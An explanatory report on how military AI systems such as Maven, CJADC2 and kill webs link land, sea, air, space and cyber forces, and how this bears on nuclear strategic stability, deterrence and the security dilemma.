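# How Military AI Links Operational Domains and Affects Strategic Stability

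## Military AI, operational domains and strategic stability

Military AI is software, mostly machine learning, that armed forces use to detect objects, predict events, recommend actions, steer weapons, or attack and defend computer networks. A machine learning program derives its rules from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote, as older software does. Operational domains are the arenas where forces operate: land, sea, air, space and cyberspace. Strategic stability most commonly means that nuclear-armed rivals have no incentive to strike first or to build up their forces.

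Military AI can affect strategic stability across operational domains because software used in one domain can affect forces in another. For instance, software that picks out trucks in satellite images may help find land-based missile launchers that some states rely on to deter a nuclear attack. Whether such connections make nuclear war or an arms race more likely is disputed. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, thinks AI has entered nuclear forces too recently for anyone to settle the question empirically. The dispute is also partly verbal, since people on different sides use the same terms for different things.

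### Four uses of military AI

Sensing and data fusion means finding objects in sensor data and combining many feeds into one picture. The US military does this with Maven Smart System, a platform built around software from the data company Palantir. The version at US Central Command drew on 179 data sources in 2024, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* (Mande and Allen, 2026), an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS. Computer-vision models search satellite and drone video for possible targets and mark each one with a yellow box on the analyst's screen. At a conference covered in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026), the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer said that Maven had helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of war with Iran. That is about 340 a day. However, the officer was promoting the system, and the count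 does not separate the software's contribution from that of the available aircraft and missiles.

A decision-support system describes a situation, predicts events or recommends actions to a human decision-maker. Israel's Lavender is an example. According to *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026), Lavender combines patterns in phone calls, messaging data, social-media connections and changes of address into a risk score for each person. It then ranks people by their inferred likelihood of posing a threat and flags those at the top for possible lethal action. Most public knowledge of Lavender comes from journalists' interviews with Israeli intelligence analysts.

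Autonomous vehicles and weapons carry out some or all of a task without human input at the time. For example, the Ukrainian manufacturer TAF Drones sells a "Last Mile module" that keeps guiding a drone to its target if Russian jamming cuts the link to the operator during an attack.

In cyber operations, the newest development is the AI agent, a program that plans and carries out a series of steps by itself. Biddle (2026), in *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies*, reported from documents obtained by The Intercept that the US military was trying to deploy autonomous agents to hack adversaries. A week earlier, Lawrence (2026), in *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations*, reported that an Army task force had "mapped out" an entire Cyber Protection Team, a defensive unit, composed of agents. Both stories concern plans more than results. US Cyber Command's funding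 request for its "AI for Cyber Operations" effort, however, rose from $5 million in fiscal 2026 to $138 million in fiscal 2027, according to Matishak (2026), in *Cyber Command turns to veteran of intelligence agencies for top AI role*.

These uses overlap in practice. Maven also proposes and ranks the aircraft or missiles that could hit a target, which is decision support.

Wood and colleagues would rather drop the phrase "military AI" altogether. Their survey covers uses ranging from target lists to aerial refuelling and office chatbots, and they conclude that a criticism of one system often doesn't apply to another. The worry about Lavender is that people hand life-and-death decisions to a ranking. With a last-mile weapon, humans have already set the limits of the attack, so the remaining worry is reliability, which can still be serious. South Korea's Cheongeom anti-tank missile uses an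 algorithm trained on more than 800,000 image frames, which Wood and colleagues calculate would amount to less than ten hours of footage at cinema speed.

Their paper deals with ethics, law and military practice, not nuclear stability, and its list of systems has no entry for cyber operations. The point still seems to apply to nuclear questions. Horowitz names several ways AI could destabilize relations between nuclear rivals, and they involve quite different systems: early-warning software that raises a false alarm, sensor networks that track submarines, and targeting tools that speed up conventional war until leaders have no time to think. Evidence about one of these is weak evidence about the others. "Military AI" is an adequate name for the whole group, but anyone making a claim about danger has to specify the use.

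### Deterrence, nuclear forces and escalation

Deterrence means discouraging an attack by making the attacker expect to lose more than it gains. The classic assumption is that a would-be attacker works this out rationally and refrains. Trinkunas and Lin (2026), in their *Introduction* to a journal roundtable on emerging technologies, think this assumption is now in doubt. The threat of retaliation only works if the victim has a second-strike capability, meaning nuclear forces and command links that can survive an attack and strike back. States get it largely by hiding and moving their nuclear forces. Acton (2013), in *Reclaiming Strategic Stability*, observed that every nuclear-armed state had road-mobile ballistic missiles, ballistic-missile submarines or both.

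Counterforce attacks target an opponent's military forces, here mainly its nuclear forces. They can be carried out without nuclear weapons. For example, a precise conventional missile might destroy a launcher, or a cyberattack might cut the launcher off from its commanders. Trinkunas and Lin see a particular danger in non-nuclear attacks because an attacker might expect the victim to hesitate to respond with nuclear weapons, even if the attack had badly damaged the victim's nuclear forces.

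Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) comprises the sensors, networks and procedures that support decisions on nuclear use and carry the orders. A state that doubts whether its missiles or its NC3 would survive an attack can adopt launch on warning, which allows it to fire after its sensors detect an attack but before the attack lands. According to Acton, the Soviet Union developed such options from the early 1970s. In the 1960s its war plans had relied entirely on pre-emption, which means striking first in the belief that the other side is about to strike. Launch on warning saves the missiles from destruction on the ground, but it leaves only minutes to check whether the warning is true.

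Escalation is the growth of a conflict past a threshold that at least one side regards as critical. Chernavskikh and Palayer (2025), in SIPRI's *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk*, a paper from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, follow the usual division into three kinds:

- Deliberate escalation is escalation that a state intends. A government that is losing a conventional war fires one nuclear weapon to frighten the invader into stopping.
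- Inadvertent escalation follows from a deliberate act whose author did not expect it to cross the other side's threshold. A state bombs a radar to clear a path for its conventional aircraft, and the opponent, which relies on the same radar to warn of nuclear attack, takes the raid for the start of one.
- Accidental escalation comes from a mistaken or unauthorised action. A missile crew misreads an exercise message as a real order and launches.

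The borders are not sharp, since a president who orders a launch on a false alarm acts both deliberately and by mistake. In 1983 the Soviet warning system Oko falsely showed an incoming American attack. The watch officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported a malfunction instead of an attack, so no leader had to decide whether to launch.

### Competing definitions of strategic stability

The theory behind the term owes most to the American strategist Thomas Schelling, who published *The Strategy of Conflict* in 1960. If each side's nuclear weapons can destroy the other's, striking first brings an advantage, and each side knows that the other knows this. In a severe crisis, a government that does not want war may still attack because waiting seems riskier.

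Later writers used the term much more broadly. Edward Warner, the US Secretary of Defense's representative at the New START arms treaty talks, found three usages, which Acton sets out. In the narrowest, strategic stability is the absence of incentives to use nuclear weapons first (crisis stability) and to build up a nuclear force (arms-race stability). In a broader usage, it is the absence of armed conflict between nuclear-armed states. In the broadest, it is a regional or global environment of peaceful and harmonious relations.

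Warner's narrow sense of stability remains a common starting point. *Stability by Any Other Name* (2025), a chapter on how national interpretations differ, adopts it as a baseline and notes that it closely follows a joint Soviet-American statement on arms negotiations. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, also defines stability as the lack of incentive to launch a nuclear first strike, and adds that secure second-strike forces strengthen it.

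Acton's own definition is tighter than Warner's. A relationship is stable if neither side has, or believes it has, a reason to change its force posture out of concern that the other might use nuclear weapons first in a crisis. Changes in posture include firing, alerting, moving and building weapons. Under this definition, crisis instability and arms-race instability are the same reaction at different speeds. A state that fears a first strike can fire within minutes, disperse its missiles within days, redeploy existing weapons over months or build more over years. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev chose redeployment in 1962, when he sent missiles to Cuba partly out of fear of an American first strike.

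Acton defines instability by the motive for using nuclear weapons. If a weak state used one to halt a conventional invasion, the result would be a disaster but would not count as instability. Acton excludes this case because sturdier missiles and better early warning reassure a government that fears a nuclear attack but do little for one that fears defeat by a stronger conventional army. Some strategists even want adversaries to fear a disarming strike, because they think this fear strengthens deterrence. A definition that covered every motive for nuclear use would hide that trade-off.

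Horowitz, by contrast, defines stability as a condition in which two or more countries perceive a stable balance of power, in intentions as well as capabilities, so that none of them needs to start or escalate a war "unless it is deliberate". This definition covers conventional war. Stability in this sense is compatible with a war that a government chooses because it sees its core interests at stake, but not with one that it starts only because it fears waiting.

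Different definitions lead to different judgments about particular wars. In the first two rows of the table, neither side has any reason to fear for its nuclear forces.

| Case | Warner's narrow sense | Warner's broader sense (no armed conflict) | Acton | Horowitz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two nuclear-armed states fight a conventional war that both want | Stable | Unstable | Stable | Stable |
| A conventional war breaks out because each side fears a conventional surprise attack | Stable | Unstable | Stable | Unstable |
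| The losing side in a conventional war fires a nuclear weapon to force a halt | Unstable | Unstable | Stable | Arguably stable, since the act is deliberate |

A war that both sides want could kill many people and still leave the relationship stable on three of the four definitions in the table, because those definitions do not equate stability with peace. Military AI raises more concern about wars that begin in mutual fear, since fast targeting software and large numbers of drones might reward whoever moves first in a conventional fight, long before nuclear weapons are involved. Horowitz's definition covers that danger directly, while on the narrow definitions it matters only once it gives a government some reason to use, alert or build nuclear weapons.

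An older criticism is that the concept of strategic stability puts too much weight on hardware. The security scholar David Yost, among others, has argued that leaders do not go to war because of the characteristics of missile forces. Acton agrees that politics drives most conflict and says advocates of stability never claimed otherwise. They are concerned with what happens once relations have already broken down and fear of the other side's first strike adds to the pressure for war. This claim is more modest than a theory of why wars occur, and easier to test.

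### The argument in four premises

The case that military AI endangers strategic stability, in Warner's narrow sense, has four premises:

1. AI links operational domains, so that an event or capability in one changes what forces in another can do or must fear.
2. Through these links, one state's deployment can endanger something that another state relies on, above all its second-strike capability.
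3. The other state perceives the danger.
4. Its response makes crises or arms races more dangerous.

SIPRI's paper describes a hypothetical case in which one state uses AI in a sophisticated cyberattack on a space system that supports both conventional and nuclear weapons, an overlap that specialists call entanglement. The attack starts in cyberspace but affects a satellite and the forces that depend on it. The victim notices the attack and responds as if its nuclear deterrent were the target.

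Each premise can fail independently. The links may not work. CSIS cites an April 2025 report by the US Government Accountability Office, which found that the Pentagon still lacked a framework to guide its plan for connecting forces across all domains. Links that work may still endanger nothing vital, even if they form a kill web, in which many sensors and weapons can each supply any step of a strike. Horowitz points out that a mobile launcher can drive away after a sensor finds it and before a weapon arrives. A rival may also fail to notice a real danger, because it cannot observe the autonomy inside a weapon the way it can count missiles.

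Finally, a worried state's response may be harmless or even helpful. The state might adopt launch on warning, as Trinkunas and Lin fear, or contribute to a security dilemma in which each side's precautions alarm the other, but it might instead put more of its weapons on submarines. Acton notes that for most of the Cold War, American submarine-launched missiles were too inaccurate to threaten Soviet strategic forces, so they made the United States safer without giving Moscow a new reason to fear a first strike.

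Premise 3 can hold even if premise 2 is false, because a state can perceive a danger that does not exist. A government that wrongly believes an enemy can track its submarines has the same motive to raise its alert level as one that is right. If the technical threat turns out to be small, premise 2 fails, but a weaker version of the argument based on fear alone may still hold.

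## How AI ties forces in different domains together

The argument's first premise is that AI links operational domains. Such links are much older than AI. In 1940, British coastal radar stations reported to command posts, which sent fighters up to meet German bombers. In *Reimagining Military C2 in the Age of AI*, Shanahan (2024) recalls that Bob Work, then US Deputy Secretary of Defense, used this system as a model for modern warfare in a 2016 speech. Work described three connected grids, one for sensors, one for command and communications, and one for weapons. Telephones were enough to connect those grids in 1940, so the premise must depend on what software adds.

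### From kill chain to kill web

A kill chain is the sequence of steps for finding and striking a target. Welch, Broyles and colleagues (2026), of the American research organisation CNA, credit the US Air Force general John Jumper with first setting out the idea. The usual American version has six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. A single crew can do all six, as when a pilot spots a tank, bombs it and circles back to check the damage.

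In a kill web, sensors and weapons in several domains can each carry out a step of an attack. Suppose a navy wants to destroy a truck that carries anti-ship missiles along an enemy coast. The ship that will fire is too far out at sea for its radar to reach the truck.

1. Find. A satellite photographs the coast, and a detection model marks whatever resembles the missile trucks in its training images, with a score for each. Mishra, Pandey and colleagues (2025), in *Code, Command, and Conflict*, report that Project Maven, the programme behind Maven Smart System, used convolutional neural networks for this. Such a network picks out small visual patterns, such as edges, and combines them into larger shapes. Analysts choose the score at which the software raises a flag. A low threshold produces many false alarms from ordinary lorries, and a high one misses real launchers.
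2. Fix. The satellite soon passes out of view, so the software sends the coordinates to a drone nearby, which specialists call cueing. The drone's camera supplies a closer view, and a second model helps the analysts to confirm what the object is and exactly where it stands.
3. Track. The drone follows the truck. The software has to work out whether the drone and the satellite have found the same vehicle. If the drone finds a launcher 10 kilometres up the road 15 minutes after the satellite image, one truck could have covered the distance at 40 kilometres an hour. If the gap is 60 kilometres, there must be two trucks. Machine learning helps when many similar vehicles are close together, because a model can compare their appearance as well as their positions.
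4. Target. Software compares the available weapons and proposes one, in this case a missile on the ship. A commander approves or rejects the proposal.
5. Engage. The ship fires. The drone keeps sending the truck's position, and the missile corrects its course in flight. An image-recognition model on board may take over for the last few seconds.
6. Assess. A model compares pictures from before and after the strike, and the commander decides whether to fire again.

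By the end, a satellite in space and a drone in the air have let a ship at sea destroy a vehicle on land.

The fourth step shows why armed forces want to pool their weapons. Suppose the enemy also has a radar nearby, and an aircraft with one bomb is available as well as the ship with its one missile. The missile has an 80% chance of destroying the radar and a 70% chance of destroying the truck. The bomb has a 70% chance against the radar but only 20% against the truck. If the navy fires the missile at its best target, the radar, and leaves the truck to the bomb, the two weapons will destroy 0.8 + 0.2 = 1 target on average. Swapping the targets raises the average to 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4. Two weapons and two targets are easy to check by hand, but ten of each can be paired in more than 3.6 million ways. Finding the best pairing is ordinary optimisation, which predates modern machine learning. Machine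 learning can help by improving the estimates of the percentages.

If the enemy shoots down the drone, the software looks for another route, perhaps through a patrol aircraft. Kim's *Multi-Domain Operations in System-Centric Warfare* describes this automatic replacement of lost nodes (sensors, command posts, relays or weapons in the network) as the reason the US military is moving from chains to webs. Substitutes can make the network much more reliable. If a chain has four links and each works 90% of the time, independently of the others, the whole chain works 0.9⁴, or about 66%, of the time. If each link has an equally reliable, independent substitute, a link fails only when both options do, which happens 1% of the time. The web then works 0.99⁴, or about 96%, of the time.

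Welch and colleagues add a third term, the kill mesh, for a network with so many possible routes that algorithms have to choose the sequence. They consider meshes more resilient than chains or webs but possibly less predictable. The case that AI does the linking is strongest for meshes. A staff with telephones and maps can run a chain and, with practice, a small web, but it could not sort through a mesh's routes fast enough to hit a truck that is driving away.

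### Functional and infrastructural links

Links between domains can be functional or infrastructural, and the two kinds behave differently when something breaks. In a functional link, one domain supplies information or effects to another, as when a satellite cues a drone. In an infrastructural link, forces in several domains depend on the same satellites, cloud computing, data or AI model.

If an enemy jams the imaging satellite, the drone no longer receives a location to search, and the ship can no longer hit a truck beyond its radar's reach. The damage spreads only along this path from satellite to drone to ship. The ship can still fire at anything its own radar detects, and the navy may limit the damage by finding another source for the missing coordinates.

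Suppose every sensor and weapon in the web sends its data through a single relay satellite, which also works 90% of the time. The 96% falls to about 86%, because all the spare routes depend on that satellite. If the enemy destroys it, the figure falls to zero, however many spare drones the navy has. Ground troops and aircraft that use the same relay lose their data at the same moment, even if they had nothing to do with the ship or the truck.

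The shared component can also be software. The Pentagon's AI chief said in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026) that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older data-analysis systems. The platform now supports logistics, readiness and budgeting as well as targeting, according to Edwards (2026) in *Cameron Stanley*. An outage could therefore disrupt targeting and fuel deliveries on the same day. A shared model can also repeat one mistake across several feeds, which matters most in warning systems.

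*How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* (Kunertova, 2026) lists ways to attack such shared components: stealing a model, corrupting its training data, blinding or deceiving sensors, or physically damaging data centres, cables and satellites. Kunertova does not consider these weaknesses fundamentally different from existing cyber risks, but expects the consequences to grow as commanders come to depend on the systems. She recommends that NATO keep secondary systems for passing information and rehearse with them, though a backup that runs through the same data centre would not help.

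### The American programme

The United States has the best-documented plan to build these links deliberately. It began as Joint All-Domain Command and Control (JADC2) and became CJADC2 in 2023, when officials added "Combined" to signal that American forces fight alongside allies (Demarest, 2023, *Why 'JADC2' needs yet another 'C,' according to Pentagon officials*). The US Government Accountability Office's *Defense Command and Control* (2025) describes CJADC2 as a concept for connecting selected American assets across all five domains. The Pentagon cannot buy it as a single system, and the army, navy and air force each contribute their own projects. The navy's project, Overmatch, is meant to connect every sensor to every weapon in the fleet.

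Kim divides CJADC2 into three functions. Sensing collects data from all domains. Making sense uses AI to help turn the data into an account of what the enemy is doing and may do next. Acting gets decisions to the forces quickly, and commanders are supposed to be able to continue on their own if the network fails. In Shanahan's view, CJADC2 largely extends the Third Offset Strategy, which Work introduced in 2014 to restore an American military advantage through AI and autonomy.

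In February 2024 the Pentagon announced a "minimum viable" version of CJADC2, which grew out of a series of experiments run by its AI office, according to Demarest's *Pentagon achieves ‘minimum viable’ version of CJADC2, Hicks says* (2024). The software industry uses "minimum viable" to describe the first version of a product that is good enough to use. The announcement therefore showed that a first version worked, but not that the services had joined their forces together. Two years later, The Watch's *Joint force, allies make progress on command and control modernization* (2026) still described CJADC2 as under way.

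### China's plan to attack the whole system

According to Kim, strategists in the People's Liberation Army (PLA) concluded in the early 1990s that the American advantage came more from how the United States linked its forces than from superior aircraft or precision weapons. This conclusion led to a doctrine called systems destruction warfare, which aims to paralyse those links instead of sinking ships and shooting down aircraft one by one. Likely targets include satellite uplinks, data centres, logistics hubs, command posts and the gateways that join the American services' networks.

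Multi-domain precision warfare, a concept China set out in 2021, is supposed to combine data from all domains with the help of AI, find the weak points in an opponent's system and direct cyberattacks, jamming, drones and long-range missiles against them in a coordinated sequence. "Precision" means choosing the right target as well as hitting it accurately. In *Pentagon's CJADC2 milestone is signal to China, officials say*, Demarest (2024) described the concept as either China's version of CJADC2 or a countermeasure to it.

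Welch and colleagues examined a large set of Chinese writings on kill webs, many of them by researchers at government or military institutions. Almost half of the articles acknowledged government or military funding. The Chinese researchers set out rules for building kill webs, model the webs mathematically, devise measures of their performance and test them in simulations. They want webs that organise and repair themselves, and their writings imply that China must be able to complete its kill chain faster than the United States completes its own.

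One problem they hope to solve is how to identify key nodes, so that the PLA can better target an opponent's reconnaissance, communications, command and strike systems. For example, a network of three sensors, two command posts and four weapons has 3 × 2 × 4 = 24 routes from a sensor to a weapon if every combination works. Losing a weapon removes 6 routes, a sensor 8 and a command post 12. If all the messages also pass through one gateway, losing it removes all 24. An attacker with one missile would aim at the gateway, even though it carries no weapons and may be nowhere near the battle.

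Once a satellite helps a ship strike a truck, an opponent that wants to protect the truck has a reason to attack the satellite. The link lets the ship do more, but it also exposes the satellite to danger from a fight on the coast.

### What is in service in late 2026

Maven is the clearest case of a fielded system. A Pentagon official quoted by Harper said that it had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, and that the war against Iran drove much of the growth. *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a wider Marine Corps licence took effect on 1 October, and *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports that every command in the service can now use the platform. User numbers are weak evidence of how well Maven connects domains, since some of these people may be managing budgets.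 But together with Maven's use in strikes on Iran, they show that a common targeting platform is past the experimental stage.

The army's new network, Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), is at an earlier stage. Two divisions tried it for more than a year before III Armored Corps began to receive it in September 2026 (Lawrence, 2026, *III Armored Corps receiving baseline NGC2 capabilities*). In October the army awarded the defence company Anduril a contract worth up to $1.8 billion over five years to extend the network, starting with I Corps (Lawrence, 2026, *Army awards Anduril contract worth up to $1.8B over five years*). Most of the army will have to wait for NGC2. The trade site MeriTalk reported that three divisions and part of a fourth had received an interim upgrade in fiscal 2026, and that NGC2 could cost more than several billion dollars a year. In August GAO recommended that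 the army draw up a detailed fielding schedule and estimate the total cost. The Pentagon replied that the army now had a schedule running to fiscal 2032, according to Executive Gov. Because NGC2 is mainly a network for land forces, its spread is better evidence of links inside the army than of links between the army and the other services.

Links across domains are further along in the Pacific. The US Army's Multi-Domain Task Forces put long-range missiles, jamming, cyber and space specialists under one headquarters. Kim writes that these task forces have coordinated sensing and strikes over long distances in recent exercises. Kim also cites the deployment in Palau of unmanned launchers that can fire at targets found by distant sensors. US Indo-Pacific Command has set up a Joint Fires Network to share targeting data with allies in real time, but Japan, Australia and other partners are only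 beginning to experiment with a common design.

There is less evidence for NATO. Mishra and colleagues call Maven a flagship element of the alliance's intelligence and surveillance programme, which suggests that it is in use but does not show how many headquarters or national forces rely on it. The "digital backbone" that Kunertova discusses, which is meant to support command across all domains, is still a plan.

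China's progress is the hardest to establish. Welch and colleagues found some evidence that Chinese institutions were developing and patenting the necessary technology, but no detailed account of the PLA using kill webs in operations, only a short defence ministry statement about improving kill chains in exercises. The lack of detail in academic journals is weak evidence that China has no working system, because such a system would be secret. Welch and colleagues note that statements by the Pentagon and the US Space Force suggest more progress than the Chinese publications reveal. Those American bodies have better intelligence, but they may also overstate China's progress to protect their budgets.

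The PLA's organisation is still changing. China created the Strategic Support Force in 2015 to bring space, cyber and electronic warfare together, and dissolved it in 2024. Takshashila Institution's *New Frontiers in China’s Military Organisation* (2025) notes that the force's space and network departments had kept overlapping functions and worked separately. The PLA has since begun to reorganise the units that supply information from space, partly to remove bottlenecks in combining data from different sensors. That change was incomplete, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *PLA Reorganizes Space Information Support and Assurance Mission*. A US Air Force think tank quoted by The Washington Times (2026) said China's wider restructuring was meant to improve joint operations across all domains, but the new structure is weaker evidence of how well the forces perform.

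### Doubts about integration

Sceptics doubt that any of these armed forces will get the connected system it describes. The political scientist Jon Lindsay attributes the problem to institutions. In *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), he and the economist Avi Goldfarb argue that machine learning makes prediction easier, and so makes the good data it depends on, and human judgement about what to do with a prediction, more valuable. Military organisations often lack one or the other. If the navy and the army label their data differently and disagree about which targets matter, a better algorithm will not resolve those differences.

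The record of CJADC2 fits this view. Six years into the effort, GAO found that the services were pursuing their projects "largely in isolation and without clear goals", and warned that the approach might deliver capability slowly "if at all". Kim adds that many of the sensors and databases are old and were not designed to work together. Working with allies is harder still, since each has its own secrecy rules, data formats and security standards. Even the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, cannot count on sharing data continuously in real time. Tighter security would slow the sharing further, but if security were loosened, an intruder could enter through the least protected member.

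Another obstacle is that most of the links in a kill web are radio signals, which an enemy can jam. Kunertova points to the war in Ukraine, where GPS jamming and communications blackouts have shaped the fighting, and expects the problem to grow as NATO relies more on AI for command. She also warns that too much noisy data can leave commanders more confused than before. Computing power is scarce too. The Pentagon official Harper quoted said the department cannot train models on classified data in commercial data centres, and called secure computing one of its biggest challenges.

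Shanahan, who worked on Project Maven and favours more AI in command, thinks people probably overestimate AI's effect on command in the short term and underestimate it in the long term. Shanahan judges AI by whether results are significantly better than they would have been without it. The number of targets struck in Iran is weak evidence of such an improvement.

These doubts weigh heavily against the idea of a seamless network across all five domains, but less against the premise, which requires only that some links work. One satellite feed that reliably directs one type of missile is enough to change the threats a missile truck's crew faces. The war in Ukraine, where jamming is heavy, provides an example. Mishra and colleagues report that Ukrainian forces used a Palantir tool to combine commercial satellite images with classified intelligence, which helped them strike Russian positions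 at long range during the liberation of Kherson.

Jamming and bad data weaken functional links between domains, since a drone that receives no cue cannot help a ship. But when domains share infrastructure, a breakdown spreads trouble from one to the others, so evidence that a common network fails easily supports the premise that AI ties domains together. The sceptics' best argument is therefore that the services remain separate. Forces that never join a common network gain nothing from it, but its failure cannot disable them all at once. In the United States, this accidental protection is shrinking as more commands move onto Maven.

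The premise that AI ties forces in different domains together holds for particular American systems, especially those that combine data and select targets. Public evidence shows that China has the ambition and has done a good deal of the research, but not that it has a working kill web. But China would not need one to exploit American links. A missile or cyberattack on one important gateway might be enough, and Kim thinks US forces must assume that their networks will be damaged early in any conflict.

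## Security interdependence and the security dilemma

A kill web connects the forces of one country, or of a country and its allies. It threatens a rival when one of its routes ends at something the rival relies on. Suppose the truck on the coast carries nuclear missiles instead of anti-ship missiles. Its owner has 20 such trucks and wants at least five to survive any attack. If the other side can find and destroy half of them, ten survive. If better software lets it destroy 90%, only two survive. The other side's software would then have left the owner without an adequate second-strike capability, even though the owner had not lost a truck or changed its plans.

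Security interdependence means that one state's security depends on what other states deploy and do. China's nuclear forces are an example. According to Brookings' *Chinese perspectives on strategic stability engagement with the United States*, China made its missiles harder to destroy by putting them on submarines and road vehicles. The United States has improved its detection of Chinese submarines in the South China Sea and the Pacific, and is trying to develop ways to monitor mobile missiles from space. The safety of China's road-mobile missiles therefore depends partly on American capabilities in space.

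The side that does the finding becomes dependent too, because it needs working satellites. Lindsay and Gartzke (2016), in *Cybersecurity and Cross-Domain Deterrence*, point out that almost everything important that satellites do, from early warning to navigation, is informational. They also note that operators control satellites entirely through electronic datalinks, which an intruder might disrupt. Jiang (2026) argues that satellite internet services such as Starlink have blurred the boundary between space security and cybersecurity.

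### The security dilemma

Interdependence does not have to cause rivalry. After Hitler came to power, Britain and France each felt safer when the other rearmed. Rivalry can arise through the security dilemma, which the political scientist John Herz described in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). Herz considered groups that live side by side with no authority above them. Each has reason to fear attack, so each gathers power to protect itself. This makes the others less secure and "compels them to prepare for the worst", and their preparations alarm the first group.

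Jervis (1978) argued in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* that states have fewer harmless precautions than householders, who can put bars on their windows without alarming anyone except burglars. Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same navy could raid any coast and cut off any rival's trade and colonies, so it threatened Germany whether or not the British meant it to.

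The dilemma is worse when leaders do not understand it. In 1949 a senator asked the US Secretary of State, Dean Acheson, whether a country with no aggressive plans had any cause to fear the NATO treaty. Acheson replied that any nation that felt targeted should remember the Biblical line about the guilty fleeing when nobody pursues them. On this view, a rival's alarm is evidence of its bad intentions. A government that reasons this way will respond with more weapons and will see no drawback to them except the expense.

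### Offence, defence and telling them apart

Jervis argued that the strength of the dilemma depends mainly on two variables. One is whether attacking is easier than defending, which affects both spending and timing.

Jervis reasoned that an advantage for defence lets an arms competition settle down. In an invented example, one side spends $100 million on forces that could attack, and the other offsets them for $50 million. The first side, alarmed in turn, offsets that with $25 million. Each reaction is half the size of the last, so the extra spending levels off at $200 million in total. If offsetting each dollar instead costs $1.50, the rounds of spending grow from $100 million to $150 million to $225 million, with no natural stopping point.

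When offence has the advantage, states in a crisis fear waiting, as Schelling described. In 1914 most European leaders believed that attacking armies had this advantage. They soon learned that trenches and machine guns favoured defenders. Jervis thinks that if they had known this beforehand, they would have rushed to their own trenches instead of into enemy territory.

The other variable is whether observers can tell offensive forces from defensive ones. A state that builds only forts makes itself safer without threatening its neighbours, because forts cannot be used to invade. When the difference is clear, peaceful states can recognise each other, and they get warning when a neighbour starts buying weapons for an attack. The Spanish statesman Salvador de Madariaga doubted that the distinction was possible, since a weapon's character depends on "which end of it you are looking at". Jervis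 accepts that many cases are unclear, but not that all are. Most delegations at the disarmament conferences between the world wars agreed that heavy tanks and mobile heavy guns were particularly useful to an attacker.

Nuclear deterrence reverses the usual meanings of "offensive" and "defensive". If each side's safety depends on both being able to retaliate, a shield over one side's cities is offensive because it would let that side attack without suffering in return. The inaccurate submarine-launched missiles of the Cold War were defensive, even though they could destroy cities.

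Jervis combined the variables into four situations, with a nuclear example for each.

| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive and defensive forces look alike | Doubly dangerous: both sides rely on vulnerable missiles aimed at each other | A dilemma, but both sides may still be able to feel safe: both rely on well-protected land missiles |
| Offensive and defensive forces look different | No dilemma, but aggression is possible: both sides rely on submarines, and submarine hunting works well | Doubly stable: both sides rely on submarines, and submarine hunting works badly |

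### How AI affects Jervis's variables

Many specialists expect military AI to change the balance between offence and defence. *Strategic Implications of Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (Black, 2026) includes this among the ways AI could increase instability. Guo Cuiping and Liu Meijun made a similar claim in a 2024 Chinese article cited by Yuan (2026). The direction of the change is much less certain. *Emerging and Disruptive Technologies, Multi-domain Complexity, and Strategic Stability* (Roberts, 2021) reviews the English-language literature for a centre at Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. Some of the works reviewed hold that new technology makes pre-emption more attractive by improving targeting, while others hold that it has the opposite effect by helping forces survive.

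Some AI systems can favour offence and others defence, so it makes little sense to ask whether AI in general favours offence. Software that finds launchers helps an attacker, while software that plans unpredictable routes for those launchers helps the defender. In cyberspace, Lindsay and Gartzke describe a race between attackers who exploit flaws and defenders who patch them, and an AI agent that finds flaws could help either side.

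The effect on distinguishability is clearer, because software has three properties that make it hard to classify.

It is hard to observe, so a government has to guess what a rival's software does, and Jervis notes that states usually calculate conservatively.

Software also changes quickly. Jervis hoped that peaceful states would get warning, because offensive weapons almost always take a fair amount of time to buy and are hard to disguise. But a software update can turn a drone fleet that looks for tanks into one that looks for missile launchers, with no visible change to the drones. Rivals still get some warning, because the fleet needs enough range and suitable weapons, and they can count drones and missiles.

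Finally, the same software can serve either purpose. Lindsay and Gartzke note that hackers use the same methods to spy on a network and to prepare to disrupt it, so a victim who discovers an intrusion cannot easily tell which is under way. Khalid (2025), in *Strategic Vulnerabilities in Space*, finds that dual-use technology and mutual distrust have helped turn space into a contested domain between the United States and China. The problem also arises at sea. TRENDS Research & Advisory's *The Strategic Implications of AI in Defense* (2024) mentions French plans to use AI to analyse underwater sound. A navy might want such software to protect its ships from attack submarines, but the software could also help it find the submarines that carry a rival's nuclear missiles. Jervis identified this difficulty with submarine hunting in the 1970s, and added that a state may research the techniques just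 to learn whether its own submarines are safe.

The line between civilian and military software is also hard to draw. *Red Lines* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, counts at least seven Chinese developers with formidable AI systems and argues that the Communist Party erases the boundaries between the state, the military and the private sector. An American planner who accepts this has no reason to treat a capable Chinese coding model as harmless, and a Chinese planner could reason in much the same way about Palantir's software.

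AI therefore pushes rivals towards the top row of the table, where offensive and defensive forces look alike, but this alone does not put them in the doubly dangerous top-left corner. Jervis thought most periods of history came closest to the top right, where states cannot read each other's intentions from their weapons but can still protect themselves at a tolerable cost. Which of the two corners nuclear-armed states are in depends largely on whether hidden missiles stay hidden, or at least on whether governments believe they do.

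### Trade, arms races, regions and cross-domain deterrence

In security interdependence, states depend on each other for their safety, even if they don't trade. This differs from economic interdependence, in which countries rely on each other for goods, markets or money. Trade gives both sides something to lose from a war, but Jervis considered this a weak restraint. Japan and the United States fought each other in the Second World War even though the United States had been Japan's most important trading partner.

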